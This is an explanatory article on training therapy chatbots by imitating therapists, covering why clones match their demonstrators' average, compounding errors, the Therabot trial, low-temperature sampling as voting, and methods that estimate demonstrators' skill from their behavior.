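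For example, suppose the best therapist begins 80% of first sessions by agreeing on an agenda, the middle one 50%, and the weakest 20%, and that the agenda itself makes no difference to patients. After the clone opens with an agenda, the probability that it is imitating the best therapist rises from 33% to 53%, and the probability that it is imitating the weakest falls from 33% to 13%. Its expected success rate is then 58%, compared with 42% after an opening without an agenda. The clone opens each way half the time, so its overall success rate is still 50%. Inferring which therapist it is imitating makes the clone consistent within a conversation but doesn't make it choose the better therapist.

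A developer can make this choice by starting every conversation with the agenda opening, which raises the rate to 58%. Adding more of the best therapist's habits would bring it closer to 70%. However, the developer needs outcomes or some other evidence of skill to identify those habits. A vague instruction may select the wrong demonstrators. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College who builds therapy chatbots, told the podcast Depresh Mode that asking a general-purpose model to act as a therapist also draws on fictional therapists, including the ones who have affairs with their clients.

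### What the result assumes

The derivation needs unlimited data, an exact fit, a state that contains everything the demonstrators used, and a clone that samples replies according to its own probabilities. It also assumes that patients react to a model's words as they would to a person's.

The developer chooses after training whether the last of the four assumptions holds. Zhang and colleagues' chess models outperformed the best players in their training data only when the researchers sampled at low temperature, which deliberately breaks the assumption.

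Nobody can satisfy the first two conditions in therapy. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about move 15, a chess game has usually reached a position their data don't cover, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. A therapy conversation almost certainly becomes unique within a few sentences. The clone then has no recorded frequencies to match and has to generalize from conversations that seem similar. The theorem doesn't cover how well it generalizes, which depends on the model and the amount of data.

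The third assumption is more subtle. The result holds even though the clone never sees the therapist's name, because in this setup the therapist's identity affects the patient only through what the therapist says. Leaving out information about the patient can matter, because that information may affect both the therapist's choice and the outcome.

### How a clone falls below average

A clone's errors can compound. A small mistake may put it in a situation its demonstrators rarely faced, where it has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. This is easiest to see in robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

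In the worst case, a clone never recovers from a slip, and all its later replies are bad because they come in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is such a slip and that a session has about 75 therapist replies, the figure used earlier. In a single session, under 4% of replies come after a slip on average. Over twelve sessions, or 900 replies, there is a 59% chance of at least one slip, and on average about a third of all replies come after it. Twelve sessions therefore produce about 110 times as many bad replies as one session.

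Therapy is probably more forgiving than this, because a patient can say "that's not what I meant" and bring the conversation back to the kind of situation the clone was trained on. In theory, too, errors don't have to compound. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of episodes a clone needs does not have to grow with their length, as long as the total outcome stays within a fixed range and the policy is no harder to learn for long episodes than for short ones. A PHQ-9 score meets the first condition, since it can't change by more than 27 points however long the treatment lasts.

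According to Tangkaratt and colleagues, demonstrators of mixed skill make the problem worse because they tend to end up in very different states. A weak therapist might argue with patients often and a strong therapist rarely, so the record would contain few examples of a strong therapist recovering from an argument. A language model's ability to infer whose style it is continuing may also lead it to repeat mistakes. If the clone happens to make a clumsy remark typical of the weakest therapist, the conversation looks more like one of that therapist's sessions, and the most probable continuation is more clumsy remarks.

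**Blends of good actions.** Suppose half of the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A model that outputs a single steering angle, trained to minimize squared error, will learn the mean of the two and drive into the obstacle. This can happen even when all the drivers are equally good. Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish this variety, in which people do different things equally well, from variety in quality. Blending can produce bad actions in both cases.

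A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, so it can give half of its probability to each of two replies without merging them. It can still mix two demonstrators' methods over time if it has no record of which one it was following. One therapist might treat panic by having patients stay with a racing heart until the fear subsides, and another by teaching them to calm themselves down. A model that starts the first treatment and switches to the second halfway through may teach the patient that the racing heart was dangerous. Suppose each therapist succeeds with 60% of patients, but a mixture of the two treatments succeeds with only 40%. A clone that has no record of the first half of treatment and again picks a therapist to imitate at random will mix the treatments in half of its cases, so its success rate will be 50%, lower than that of either therapist. This might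 happen with a model that has a short memory or was trained on single sessions cut out of longer treatments, but not with an exact clone, because its state includes the earlier sessions.

**Information missing from the record.** Suppose a patient falls silent. The patient is equally likely to be close to tears, in which case it is best to wait, or to have lost their train of thought, in which case a question helps. The moment goes well 80% of the time after the right response and 40% after the wrong one. A therapist who can always tell the two cases apart from the patient's face therefore succeeds 80% of the time. The transcripts show only a silence, followed by waiting in half of the cases and a question in the other half. A clone trained on them that reproduces these frequencies perfectly will choose the right response half the time and succeed 60% of the time.

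This loss remains even with unlimited data and an exact fit. Only better records can fix it. The same is true in robotics, where, as Gao and colleagues point out, a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. A clone of skilled therapists could therefore lose more than a clone of mediocre ones, if part of the therapists' skill is noticing things that a transcript leaves out.

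### Therabot

The best-documented attempt to train a therapy chatbot on different kinds of demonstrators is Therabot, which Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began at Dartmouth in 2019. They needed three sets of training data. They called the results of the first two "dramatic failures," according to *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

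The first version of the chatbot learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations on internet forums where people discuss their mental health. The team chose this data partly because studies of cancer survivors had found that such networks improve mental health. Jacobson described what happened in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* When the team typed that they were feeling depressed and asked what to do, the model replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it felt depressed every day, had a hard time getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over. This was quite accurate imitation, because people on such forums often answer a post about depression by describing their own. Such a reply may comfort the person who posted, but it is alarming from a therapist.

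For the second version, the team used thousands of videos made to train psychotherapists, some with real patients and some with actors. This model's reply to the same question was "mm-hmm." Within about five turns, it often traced the user's problems to their parents, whom nobody had mentioned. The team judged about one reply in ten acceptable, meaning personalized and clinically appropriate.

Unequal skill is unlikely to be the main reason for this failure, because people who make teaching videos presumably try to show good therapy. Jacobson attributes the failure to the change of medium. In a room, "mm-hmm" comes with a nod and an attentive face and encourages the patient to go on, but in a chat window it is nearly useless. The video showed the nod, but a model trained on the words could not learn from it, and the demonstrators had never had to manage without it. So even a perfect copy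 of an excellent therapist's words may be poor therapy if the therapist's gestures and expressions also helped the patient.

The team then wrote its own demonstrations. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. They went chapter by chapter through the manuals of treatments that had worked in randomized trials, picked out the techniques that suit a text conversation, and wrote both the patient's and the therapist's lines. A second team member reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that the expert team included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, though Jacobson says graduate students and undergraduates also wrote dialogues. About six months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the team rated roughly nine replies in ten as acceptable.

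This is still behavior cloning, so the model still reproduces the average of its demonstrators, who are now the writers. It imitates what they thought a good therapist would say, and review by a colleague makes their lines more alike. Outcomes influence the lines indirectly, because the manuals describe treatments that beat a comparison in trials. Those trials support each treatment as a whole, but nobody has tested the individual lines.

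The team next spent two years trying to provoke harmful replies. For instance, they asked for help losing weight, as someone with an eating disorder might, or argued that a suffering person should be free to end their life. Whenever the model answered badly, they added training data with a better answer. This is also a standard remedy for compounding errors, because it supplies demonstrations for the situations the clone gets into.

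### What the trial tested

Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health with clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The researchers planned to enroll 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. They gave half access to the chatbot for eight weeks, asked them to use it during the first four, and put the other half on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among users with generalized anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders.

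These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Comparing users with people on the waiting list removes that improvement, and Jacobson describes the effects on this measure as large and similar to those of the best in-person therapy. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, and it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's particular replies from the effect of getting some help and attention.

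The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* credits the expert dialogues for the chatbot's effectiveness. The trial can't show this, because everyone who used a chatbot used the same one. Testing the effect of the training data would have required comparing that chatbot with one trained on real sessions, or with a general-purpose chatbot. The best evidence that the dialogues mattered is that acceptable replies rose from one in ten to nine in ten between two versions of the chatbot. It is hard to believe that the data had nothing to do with such a large difference. But the team rated its own work, the versions were made at different times, and the ratings didn't measure whether patients improved.

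People also monitored the conversations, which makes it harder to credit the training data alone. Jacobson and others read every message during the first half of the trial, usually within an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses 13 times. The team had not expected some users to describe symptoms of sexually transmitted diseases and ask how to treat them. Therabot gave these users medical advice instead of referring them to a doctor, though Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable. Written demonstrations only cover situations that their writers think of, so a record of real sessions would be more likely to include the unexpected ones.

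### Chatbots trained on real therapy

Companies with large archives of therapy have gone back to training on real sessions. The clearest case is the online therapy company Talkspace. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, an investigation based on court records and the company's statements to investors, reports that chief executive Jon Cohen described an archive of 140 million messages, 8 billion words and 6.2 million assessments, and said on an earnings call that the data had helped train a chatbot. MarketBeat's summary of Cohen's remarks also describes the chatbot as "trained and fine-tuned" on the company's dataset. Talkspace launched the chatbot in June under the name Tee (Talkspace, 2026).

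Talkspace's archive avoids the trouble that Therabot had with its videos. Patients on the platform mainly exchange text messages with their therapists, as the Proof News reporter Annie Gilbertson explained to Hepburn in *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?* The therapists couldn't see a patient's face or hear their tone of voice, so the archive contains most of what they knew, and their replies were written to be read. These conditions are much closer to those under which a clone matches the average of its demonstrators. But Talkspace's network has about 6,000 therapists, and if Tee learned from all of their messages equally, the theory guarantees at most that it would match the average Talkspace therapist. The messages also arrive hours apart, so a chatbot that answers at once will get into conversations that the archive doesn't contain.

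The 6.2 million assessments could be more useful than the messages for improving on average practice. If they include repeated symptom scores, the company could link them to therapists and see whose patients improve. Nothing Cohen told investors in these accounts indicates that Talkspace used the assessments to choose which messages to copy.

The company Slingshot combines real records with expert correction. It says it first trained its chatbot, Ash, on a very large set of behavioral health data covering dozens of styles of therapy, and that its clinical team then fine-tuned the model. Training on that many styles risks blending them, and the fine-tuning may or may not correct this.

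WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes a website that bought audio of therapy sessions, apparently from clients who sometimes recorded without telling their therapist. A therapist who came across the site suspected that the buyer was training a chatbot. A model trained on such recordings would copy whichever therapists had clients willing to sell, and its developer would have no record of how those clients fared.

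## When can cloning beat the average without outcome data?

An exact clone matches the average of its demonstrators because it picks each reply as often as they did. After training, a developer can make the clone favor its most probable reply by lowering a setting called the temperature. Depending on the conditions, the clone may then outperform every demonstrator, even without outcome data, or it may get worse.

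### How low-temperature sampling works

A language model computes a score for each possible next action. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Low-temperature sampling divides the scores by a number *τ* below 1 before this step, which widens the gaps between them. In terms of the clone's original probabilities, the new ones are:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

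When the patient says "I couldn't get up on Monday," therapists respond with a question 60% of the time, reassurance 30% and a third reply 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The question rises to 78%, while reassurance falls to 20% and the third reply to 2%. At a temperature of 0.25, the question rises to 94%, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

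Picking the clone's most probable reply amounts to taking a vote among the therapists. Suppose ten therapists have equal caseloads and each has one reply they always give to this remark. The clone's probability of asking a question is then the share of therapists who would ask one, so its most probable reply is the one with the most votes. A therapist whose replies vary splits their vote among them. In practice the votes are not quite equal, because a clone gives more weight to therapists with more recorded sessions.

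Zhang and colleagues proved that a clone beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable action would beat that demonstrator. Whether a clone can do this therefore depends on how often the most common action is also the right one.

### The same accuracy, opposite results

Suppose the therapists choose the right reply 40% of the time in some situation, and so does an ordinary clone. In one case, their errors are spread over six wrong replies, each chosen 10% of the time. In the other, they share a habit and give the same wrong reply the other 60% of the time. The table gives the clone's chance of choosing the right reply.

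| Temperature | Errors scattered over six replies | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, a clone is right in every situation where the right reply is more common than any single wrong one, even if most therapists get it wrong, as in a split of 40%, 35% and 25%. Suppose the therapists are right 40% of the time in every situation. In half of all situations their errors are spread widely enough that the right reply is still the most common, and in the other half they all make the same error. The clone will then be right 50% of the time, which beats the therapists' average. It would not beat the average if the right reply were the most common in 40% of situations or fewer.

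Voting can help even with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues consider a demonstrator who knows the best action but sometimes picks an action at random. The best action is still the demonstrator's most common choice, so a clone sampled at low temperature picks it every time.

### Chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained three models, one each on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being told the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels.

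At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At normal temperature, neither model surpassed the players it was trained on. Under the usual rating formula, the first model's lead of about 500 points over its strongest training players corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against them.

To see where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate 100 games the first model played at the low temperature. Compared with sampling at normal temperature, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. The model still found Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. These results fit their explanation that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different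 players blunder in different ways. The vote mostly removes blunders, and they found no evidence that it produces ideas a human expert couldn't have had.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Moves did vary less in the data with higher rating cutoffs, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The measure also doesn't show whether players make the same mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a fairly small model that isn't given the board position can't get much beyond 1500, whatever its training data.

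Cloning preserves habits that players share. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined Maia, a chess program cloned from human players, for biases already documented in people, and found most of them in its moves. For example, Maia favored captures and checks more than the much stronger program Leela did, though it showed no stronger bias against moving pieces backward.

### Simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In "denoising," the model removes scattered errors. In "selection," it follows different demonstrators in different situations. In "generalization," it combines their knowledge to answer questions none of them could.

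They tested all three with a large network of invented facts. The network kept the structure of a real database but replaced its people, places and other entities with fictional ones, so that a language model could not already know the answers. For the denoising test, they gave each simulated expert its own copy of the network, in which some facts were correct and each of the rest contained a randomly chosen wrong entity. They then trained a small language model on paragraphs generated from these copies. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At normal temperature, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

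The vote explains this well. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to any question, and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so a wrong answer rarely gets 20 votes. But Abreu and colleagues built that scatter into the experiment. It shows that a language model can carry out such a vote, but not whether real people's errors are scattered enough for the vote to succeed. They write that people who aren't experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it.

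Selection can work even with shared misconceptions, provided that people contribute more on the subjects they know. For two demonstrators *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a clone sampling at normal temperature can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s) - r_b(s))\,(g(a \mid s) - g(b \mid s))\big] > 0$$

Here *r<sub>a</sub>*(*s*) is the expected outcome when demonstrator *a* handles situation *s*, and *g*(*a* given *s*) is the probability that a record of that situation comes from *a*. The condition is that each demonstrator tends to supply more of the data in situations where they get better results.

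In the clinic with panic and grief patients, therapist A gets 8 points with panic and 4 with grief, and therapist B gets 3 and 7. If the clinic sends a share *w* of each group to the therapist who treats it better, the clone averages 3.5 + 4*w* points. The condition holds when *w* exceeds 50%. But the clone beats A, who would average 6 points over the whole caseload, only when *w* exceeds 62.5%, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient for beating A.

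Lowering the temperature exaggerates the clinic's existing pattern of assigning patients to therapists. Suppose the two therapists use different methods and the clinic sends 55% of each group to the better therapist for that group. An ordinary clone averages 5.7 points. At a temperature near zero, the clone uses A's method for all panic patients and B's for all grieving ones, and averages 7.5. If the clinic sends only 45% of each group to the better therapist, lowering the temperature reduces the average from 5.3 to 3.5.

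In the selection experiment, a model trained on the writing of experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts was nearly perfect, provided there were enough experts and they strongly tended to write about what they knew. Therapists can't choose their topics as freely as a lawyer who skips the medical questions on an internet forum, because they have to respond to whatever the patient brings up. Referrals to specialists provide some selection, but clinics that assign new patients to whoever has room provide almost none.

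Generalization was the hardest. The researchers asked questions that required linking a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, such as a person's employer and that employer's home city. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple word statistics. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. A therapy model might similarly combine one therapist's approach to panic with another's to grief for a patient who has both, but treatments, unlike these facts, can interfere with each other.

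### A formula that imitates one clinician

Psychologists noticed the advantage of a consistent copy before language models existed. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) worked out when a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments would predict better than the clinician. The formula might describe how a psychologist weighs several test scores when estimating how disturbed a patient is. Fitting it is a simple form of behavior cloning because it uses the psychologist's estimates and never the correct answers.

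Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 publications on such formulas, using an equation that separates a judge's knowledge from their consistency:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

The judge's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between their judgments and the truth. *R<sub>e</sub>* is how well the available information can predict the truth, *G* is how well the judge weighs that information, and *R<sub>s</sub>* is how consistently they apply those weights. *C* captures any valid insight missed by a formula fitted to their judgments. The formula is perfectly consistent but lacks that insight, so its accuracy is *G* × *R<sub>e</sub>*. When *C* is zero, the judge's accuracy is *G* × *R<sub>e</sub>* × *R<sub>s</sub>*. If *G* is 0.9, *R<sub>e</sub>* is 0.6 and *R<sub>s</sub>* is 0.8, the judge's accuracy is then 0.43 and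 the formula's is 0.54. The formula removes the judge's inconsistency but keeps any mistaken weights, because it has the same *G*.

Across all fields, the formulas did better than the people on average, but the gains were small among medical and clinical experts. The formula did better in eight of the 13 comparisons that Kaufmann and Wittmann list for these experts, and the median gain in correlation across the 13 was 0.03. In the other five, the experts presumably knew something that the formula left out, so some of their apparent inconsistency was skill.

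Similarly, in the earlier example of the silent patient, a low-temperature clone would treat the therapists' sensible responses to the patient's face as noise and always do the same thing, so it would still succeed only 60% of the time.

### Votes among doctors

Studies of pooled diagnoses give better evidence about whether clinicians' errors scatter, because researchers can compare each diagnosis with a known answer. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) used 1,333 written cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students practice. Each case had ten independent answers, which could be ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was in the top three of a single person's list 46% of the time and in the top three of the combined list 76% of the time.

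A diagnosis can be wrong in many ways. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, analyzed 40,762 physician responses to 2,133 cases on the same platform. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis 49% of the time, but groups of five failed 22% of the time. Language models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so the votes of several models are less independent than they look. The researchers caution that the platform's editors select the cases, so the gains in ordinary practice are probably smaller.

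Voting improves diagnoses less reliably when doctors see the patient themselves. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated votes among British general practitioners. With written cases, voting improved accuracy in eight cases out of nine. When 30 doctors interviewed actors playing patients, without computer assistance, voting reduced accuracy in five cases out of 12. The doctors in the second study were individually right less often, 48% of the time instead of 63%, and voting lowers accuracy whenever a particular wrong diagnosis is the most common answer. Letting the most experienced doctor decide also generally lowered accuracy.

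Beating the average is also easier than beating the best member of the group. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study, led by Ralf Kurvers, that used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups outperformed their best member only when the members had similar accuracy. When abilities differed too much, relying on the best doctor worked better. Therapists differ little in their average results, so in this respect they seem to be good candidates for a vote.

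### Counting replies instead of words

A vote on diagnoses requires someone to decide which answers count as the same. Kurvers and colleagues matched the doctors' free text to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" counted as one answer. They criticize an earlier paper, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), for merging synonyms only when the diagnosis was correct, which gave correct answers an unfair advantage.

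A language model that writes at low temperature has no such matching step, because it chooses one word fragment at a time. Suppose 60% of therapists would respond to a remark with a question, split evenly among ten wordings that each begin with a different word. The other 40% would offer reassurance, always beginning with "I'm." The most probable first word is then "I'm," at 40%, while the first word of each question has a probability of only 6%. The clone therefore reassures the patient, although most therapists would have asked a question.

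Lowering the temperature favors stock phrases over replies tailored to the patient, because everyone words stock phrases the same way. Therabot's second version already tended to answer "mm-hmm," and a lower temperature would probably make such a clone do so more often. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling many replies at normal temperature, grouping those with the same meaning, and choosing from the largest group. The problem is much smaller in chess, because there is essentially one way to write a given move.

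### Which mistakes do therapists share?

Voting is best at removing lapses, such as forgetting what a patient said last week, misjudging a joke or giving advice too soon because the session is running late. Any therapist may make these mistakes, but different therapists rarely make them at the same point in the same conversation. If the earlier clone, which slips once in 1,000 replies, gives nearly all of the remaining probability to one good reply, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of any slip in twelve sessions from 59% to about 0.1%. But lowering the temperature only helps with slips that come from sampling an improbable reply. If the clone misinterprets the situation, its most probable reply may be the mistake.

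Removing lapses would probably help patients less than it helps a chess player, because a mistake does less harm in therapy than in chess. Much of the variation between therapists also seems to make little difference to symptoms, and choosing the most common of several equally good replies gains nothing. Nobody appears to have measured whether lowering a therapy model's temperature improves patients' outcomes.

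There is also evidence that therapists share a blind spot about patients who get worse. In a study by Hannan and others, described in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, therapists predicted that 3 of 550 patients would be worse off at the end of treatment, but 40 were. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* likewise cites research in which therapists were less likely than their patients to recognize that treatment was failing. If most therapists carry on as usual with a patient who is getting worse, a low-temperature clone will do so even more reliably, and it will drop the changes of plan made by the few therapists who noticed.

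The therapists' predictions were somewhat reasonable, since only 7% of the patients deteriorated and "will not get worse" was more likely to be right for almost any individual. But a clinic needs to identify the patients who will deteriorate, and a rule that always follows the most common judgment is badly suited to that. Such a rule would also miss any effective technique that most therapists avoid, for instance because it makes them uncomfortable. A larger clinic or a longer record would not help, because more data would only make the clone match the majority more closely.

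A method can overrule a mistaken majority only if it gives some demonstrators more weight than others. *REALM* (2026) does this by estimating each labeler's reliability. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest when the training data came from one reliable labeler and two who answered almost at random.

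## Can skill be inferred from behavior alone?

A clinic has to know who its better therapists are before it can give them more weight. Earlier studies found that experience and other personal characteristics are little help in identifying them. But the clinic also has a record of what its therapists did, and several methods try to estimate skill from such records without using outcomes.

### Raters of unknown accuracy

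The idea comes from medical records. Several clinicians may answer the same question about a patient differently, and often nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway.

The information comes from how often the observers agree. Suppose three raters judge whether each of many patients is depressed, and they are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, whether or not the patient is depressed. If their mistakes are independent, the first two agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Let *c<sub>ij</sub>* be twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is rater *i*'s accuracy, then *c<sub>ij</sub>* = (2*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1)(2*p<sub>j</sub>* − 1), and so

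$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

The square root is 0.8, which makes the first rater's accuracy 90%. The calculation never uses the right answers.

Dawid and Skene's full model allows more than two answers and gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of patient. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains how the algorithm fits this model. The algorithm starts with a guess at the error rates and calculates how probable each answer is for each patient. It then treats those probabilities as the truth, re-estimates every rater's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A poor starting guess can lead it to a wrong solution.

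The estimated accuracies then determine each rater's weight in a vote. In the example, the best weights are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 (the logarithm of each rater's odds of being right), so the first rater overrules the other two even when they agree. A simple majority would be right 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first rater alone. On 108 items labeled by 39 online workers, Ibrahim and colleagues report an error rate of 21% for majority voting and 12% for Dawid and Skene's method. The gains on two other datasets were smaller.

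Inferring skill from agreement depends on the raters making their mistakes independently. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that raters with similar training may respond alike, which would make a shared mistake look like accuracy. Still, agreement does seem to be a good sign of skill in some medical work. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose decisions were most similar to everyone else's tended to be the most accurate, including in diagnosing breast and skin cancer.

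### Demonstrators who miss, and demonstrators who guess

Therapists' replies are harder to compare than diagnoses, because no two therapists face the same patient at the same point in the same conversation, and several replies may be equally good. Methods that infer demonstrators' skill from their behavior therefore need a stronger assumption about the mistakes less skilled demonstrators make.

VILD (Tangkaratt et al., 2019) models every demonstrator as intending to take the best action but possibly carrying it out badly. The recorded action is the hidden intended action plus random noise. VILD estimates how much noise each demonstrator adds, with less noise meaning more skill. At the same time, it estimates a reward function that the intended actions would maximize and trains a policy on that reward through practice in a simulator.

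VILD correctly ranked ten simulated demonstrators by skill. On a running-robot task where the noise matched VILD's assumptions, it scored 4,559, while the best competing method scored 1,244. With a different kind of noise, VILD still scored 4,394, but a simpler version of VILD that did not favor the more skilled demonstrators during training fell from 1,848 to 1,159.

The assumption that errors are unintended fits a demonstrator whose hand shakes on a joystick. It fits therapy less well, because a therapist who gives bad advice has usually chosen that advice deliberately, through poor judgment.

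Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume instead that weaker demonstrators guess. Their method, ILEED, models demonstrator *i* as following a shared good policy *π*\* some of the time and otherwise picking at random from the set of possible actions, *A*:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

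Here *ρ<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is the demonstrator's skill in state *s*, from 0 to 1. ILEED finds the policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable, and it needs no simulator.

Because skill can vary by state, ILEED can combine the strengths of different demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues tested this with three simulated demonstrators, each of which was competent at one of three small navigation tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED's policy earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. The clinic where one therapist is good with panic and the other with grief is a similar case, but the therapist who is weak with grief doesn't reply at random.

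ILEED also estimated the skill of amateur chess players in five rating groups from their endgames. Its estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two were almost tied. This is evidence that behavior can reveal human skill, at least in positions with few good moves.

The results with a robot arm were less clear. Six people of varying ability had used the arm to put a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven subsets of this data, ILEED's policy succeeded 66% of the time, against 62% for an ordinary clone with a memory of earlier steps. Sorting people by skill should help most when the data comes from all six operators, but in that case both policies succeeded 78% of the time.

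ILEED can also assign high skill to demonstrators just because they share the majority's habit. Suppose there are four possible replies when a patient avoids a painful topic. Two therapists always offer reassurance and a third always asks a question, which is the better reply. If reassurance is the good policy and the third therapist replies at random, the probability of one recorded reply from each is 1 × 1 × ¼, or 25%. If asking a question is the good policy and the other two reply at random, the probability is ¼ × ¼ × 1, or about 6%. ILEED selects the first explanation because it is more probable, and so assigns the best therapist a skill of zero.

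### How LEOS-IL scores actions

LEOS-IL, the 2026 method of Pan and colleagues, drops the idea that poor actions are random. It assumes that there is one good way of acting and one bad way, and that the bad way may be just as consistent as the good one. Each demonstrator's record is a mixture of the two:

$$d_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, d_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is how often demonstrator *i*'s record contains action *a* in state *s*, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the demonstrator's expertise, the share of their actions that come from the good policy. Demonstrators differ only in *α<sub>i</sub>*.

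Nobody has labeled the actions as good or bad, but the record does show who took each one. If good actions are more common among skilled demonstrators, then an action that probably came from a skilled demonstrator is probably good. LEOS-IL trains a neural network to give each action a score *f*, the probability that it is good if good and bad actions are equally common to begin with. When all demonstrators contribute equally, the score implies a probability that the action came from demonstrator *i*:

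$$P(i \mid s,a) = \frac{\alpha_i f + (1-\alpha_i)(1-f)}{\sum_j \left[\alpha_j f + (1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\right]}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities predict the actual demonstrators as well as possible.

In the main test, six demonstrators have expertise levels evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.90. The denominator is always 3, so a certainly good action has a 30% chance of coming from the best demonstrator and a 3% chance of coming from the worst. For a certainly bad action, the two percentages are reversed. If the best demonstrator produces 25% of the actions of some kind, those actions must have a score of 0.81.

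The formula requires the expertise levels, which are also unknown, so LEOS-IL estimates the scores and the expertise levels in turn, as Dawid and Skene's method does. It starts with random expertise levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and trains the scores on them. It then sets each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and trains the scores again. Sometimes the estimates collapse until all the demonstrators look equally skilled. If the variance of the estimates falls below a small threshold, LEOS-IL starts again from new random values.

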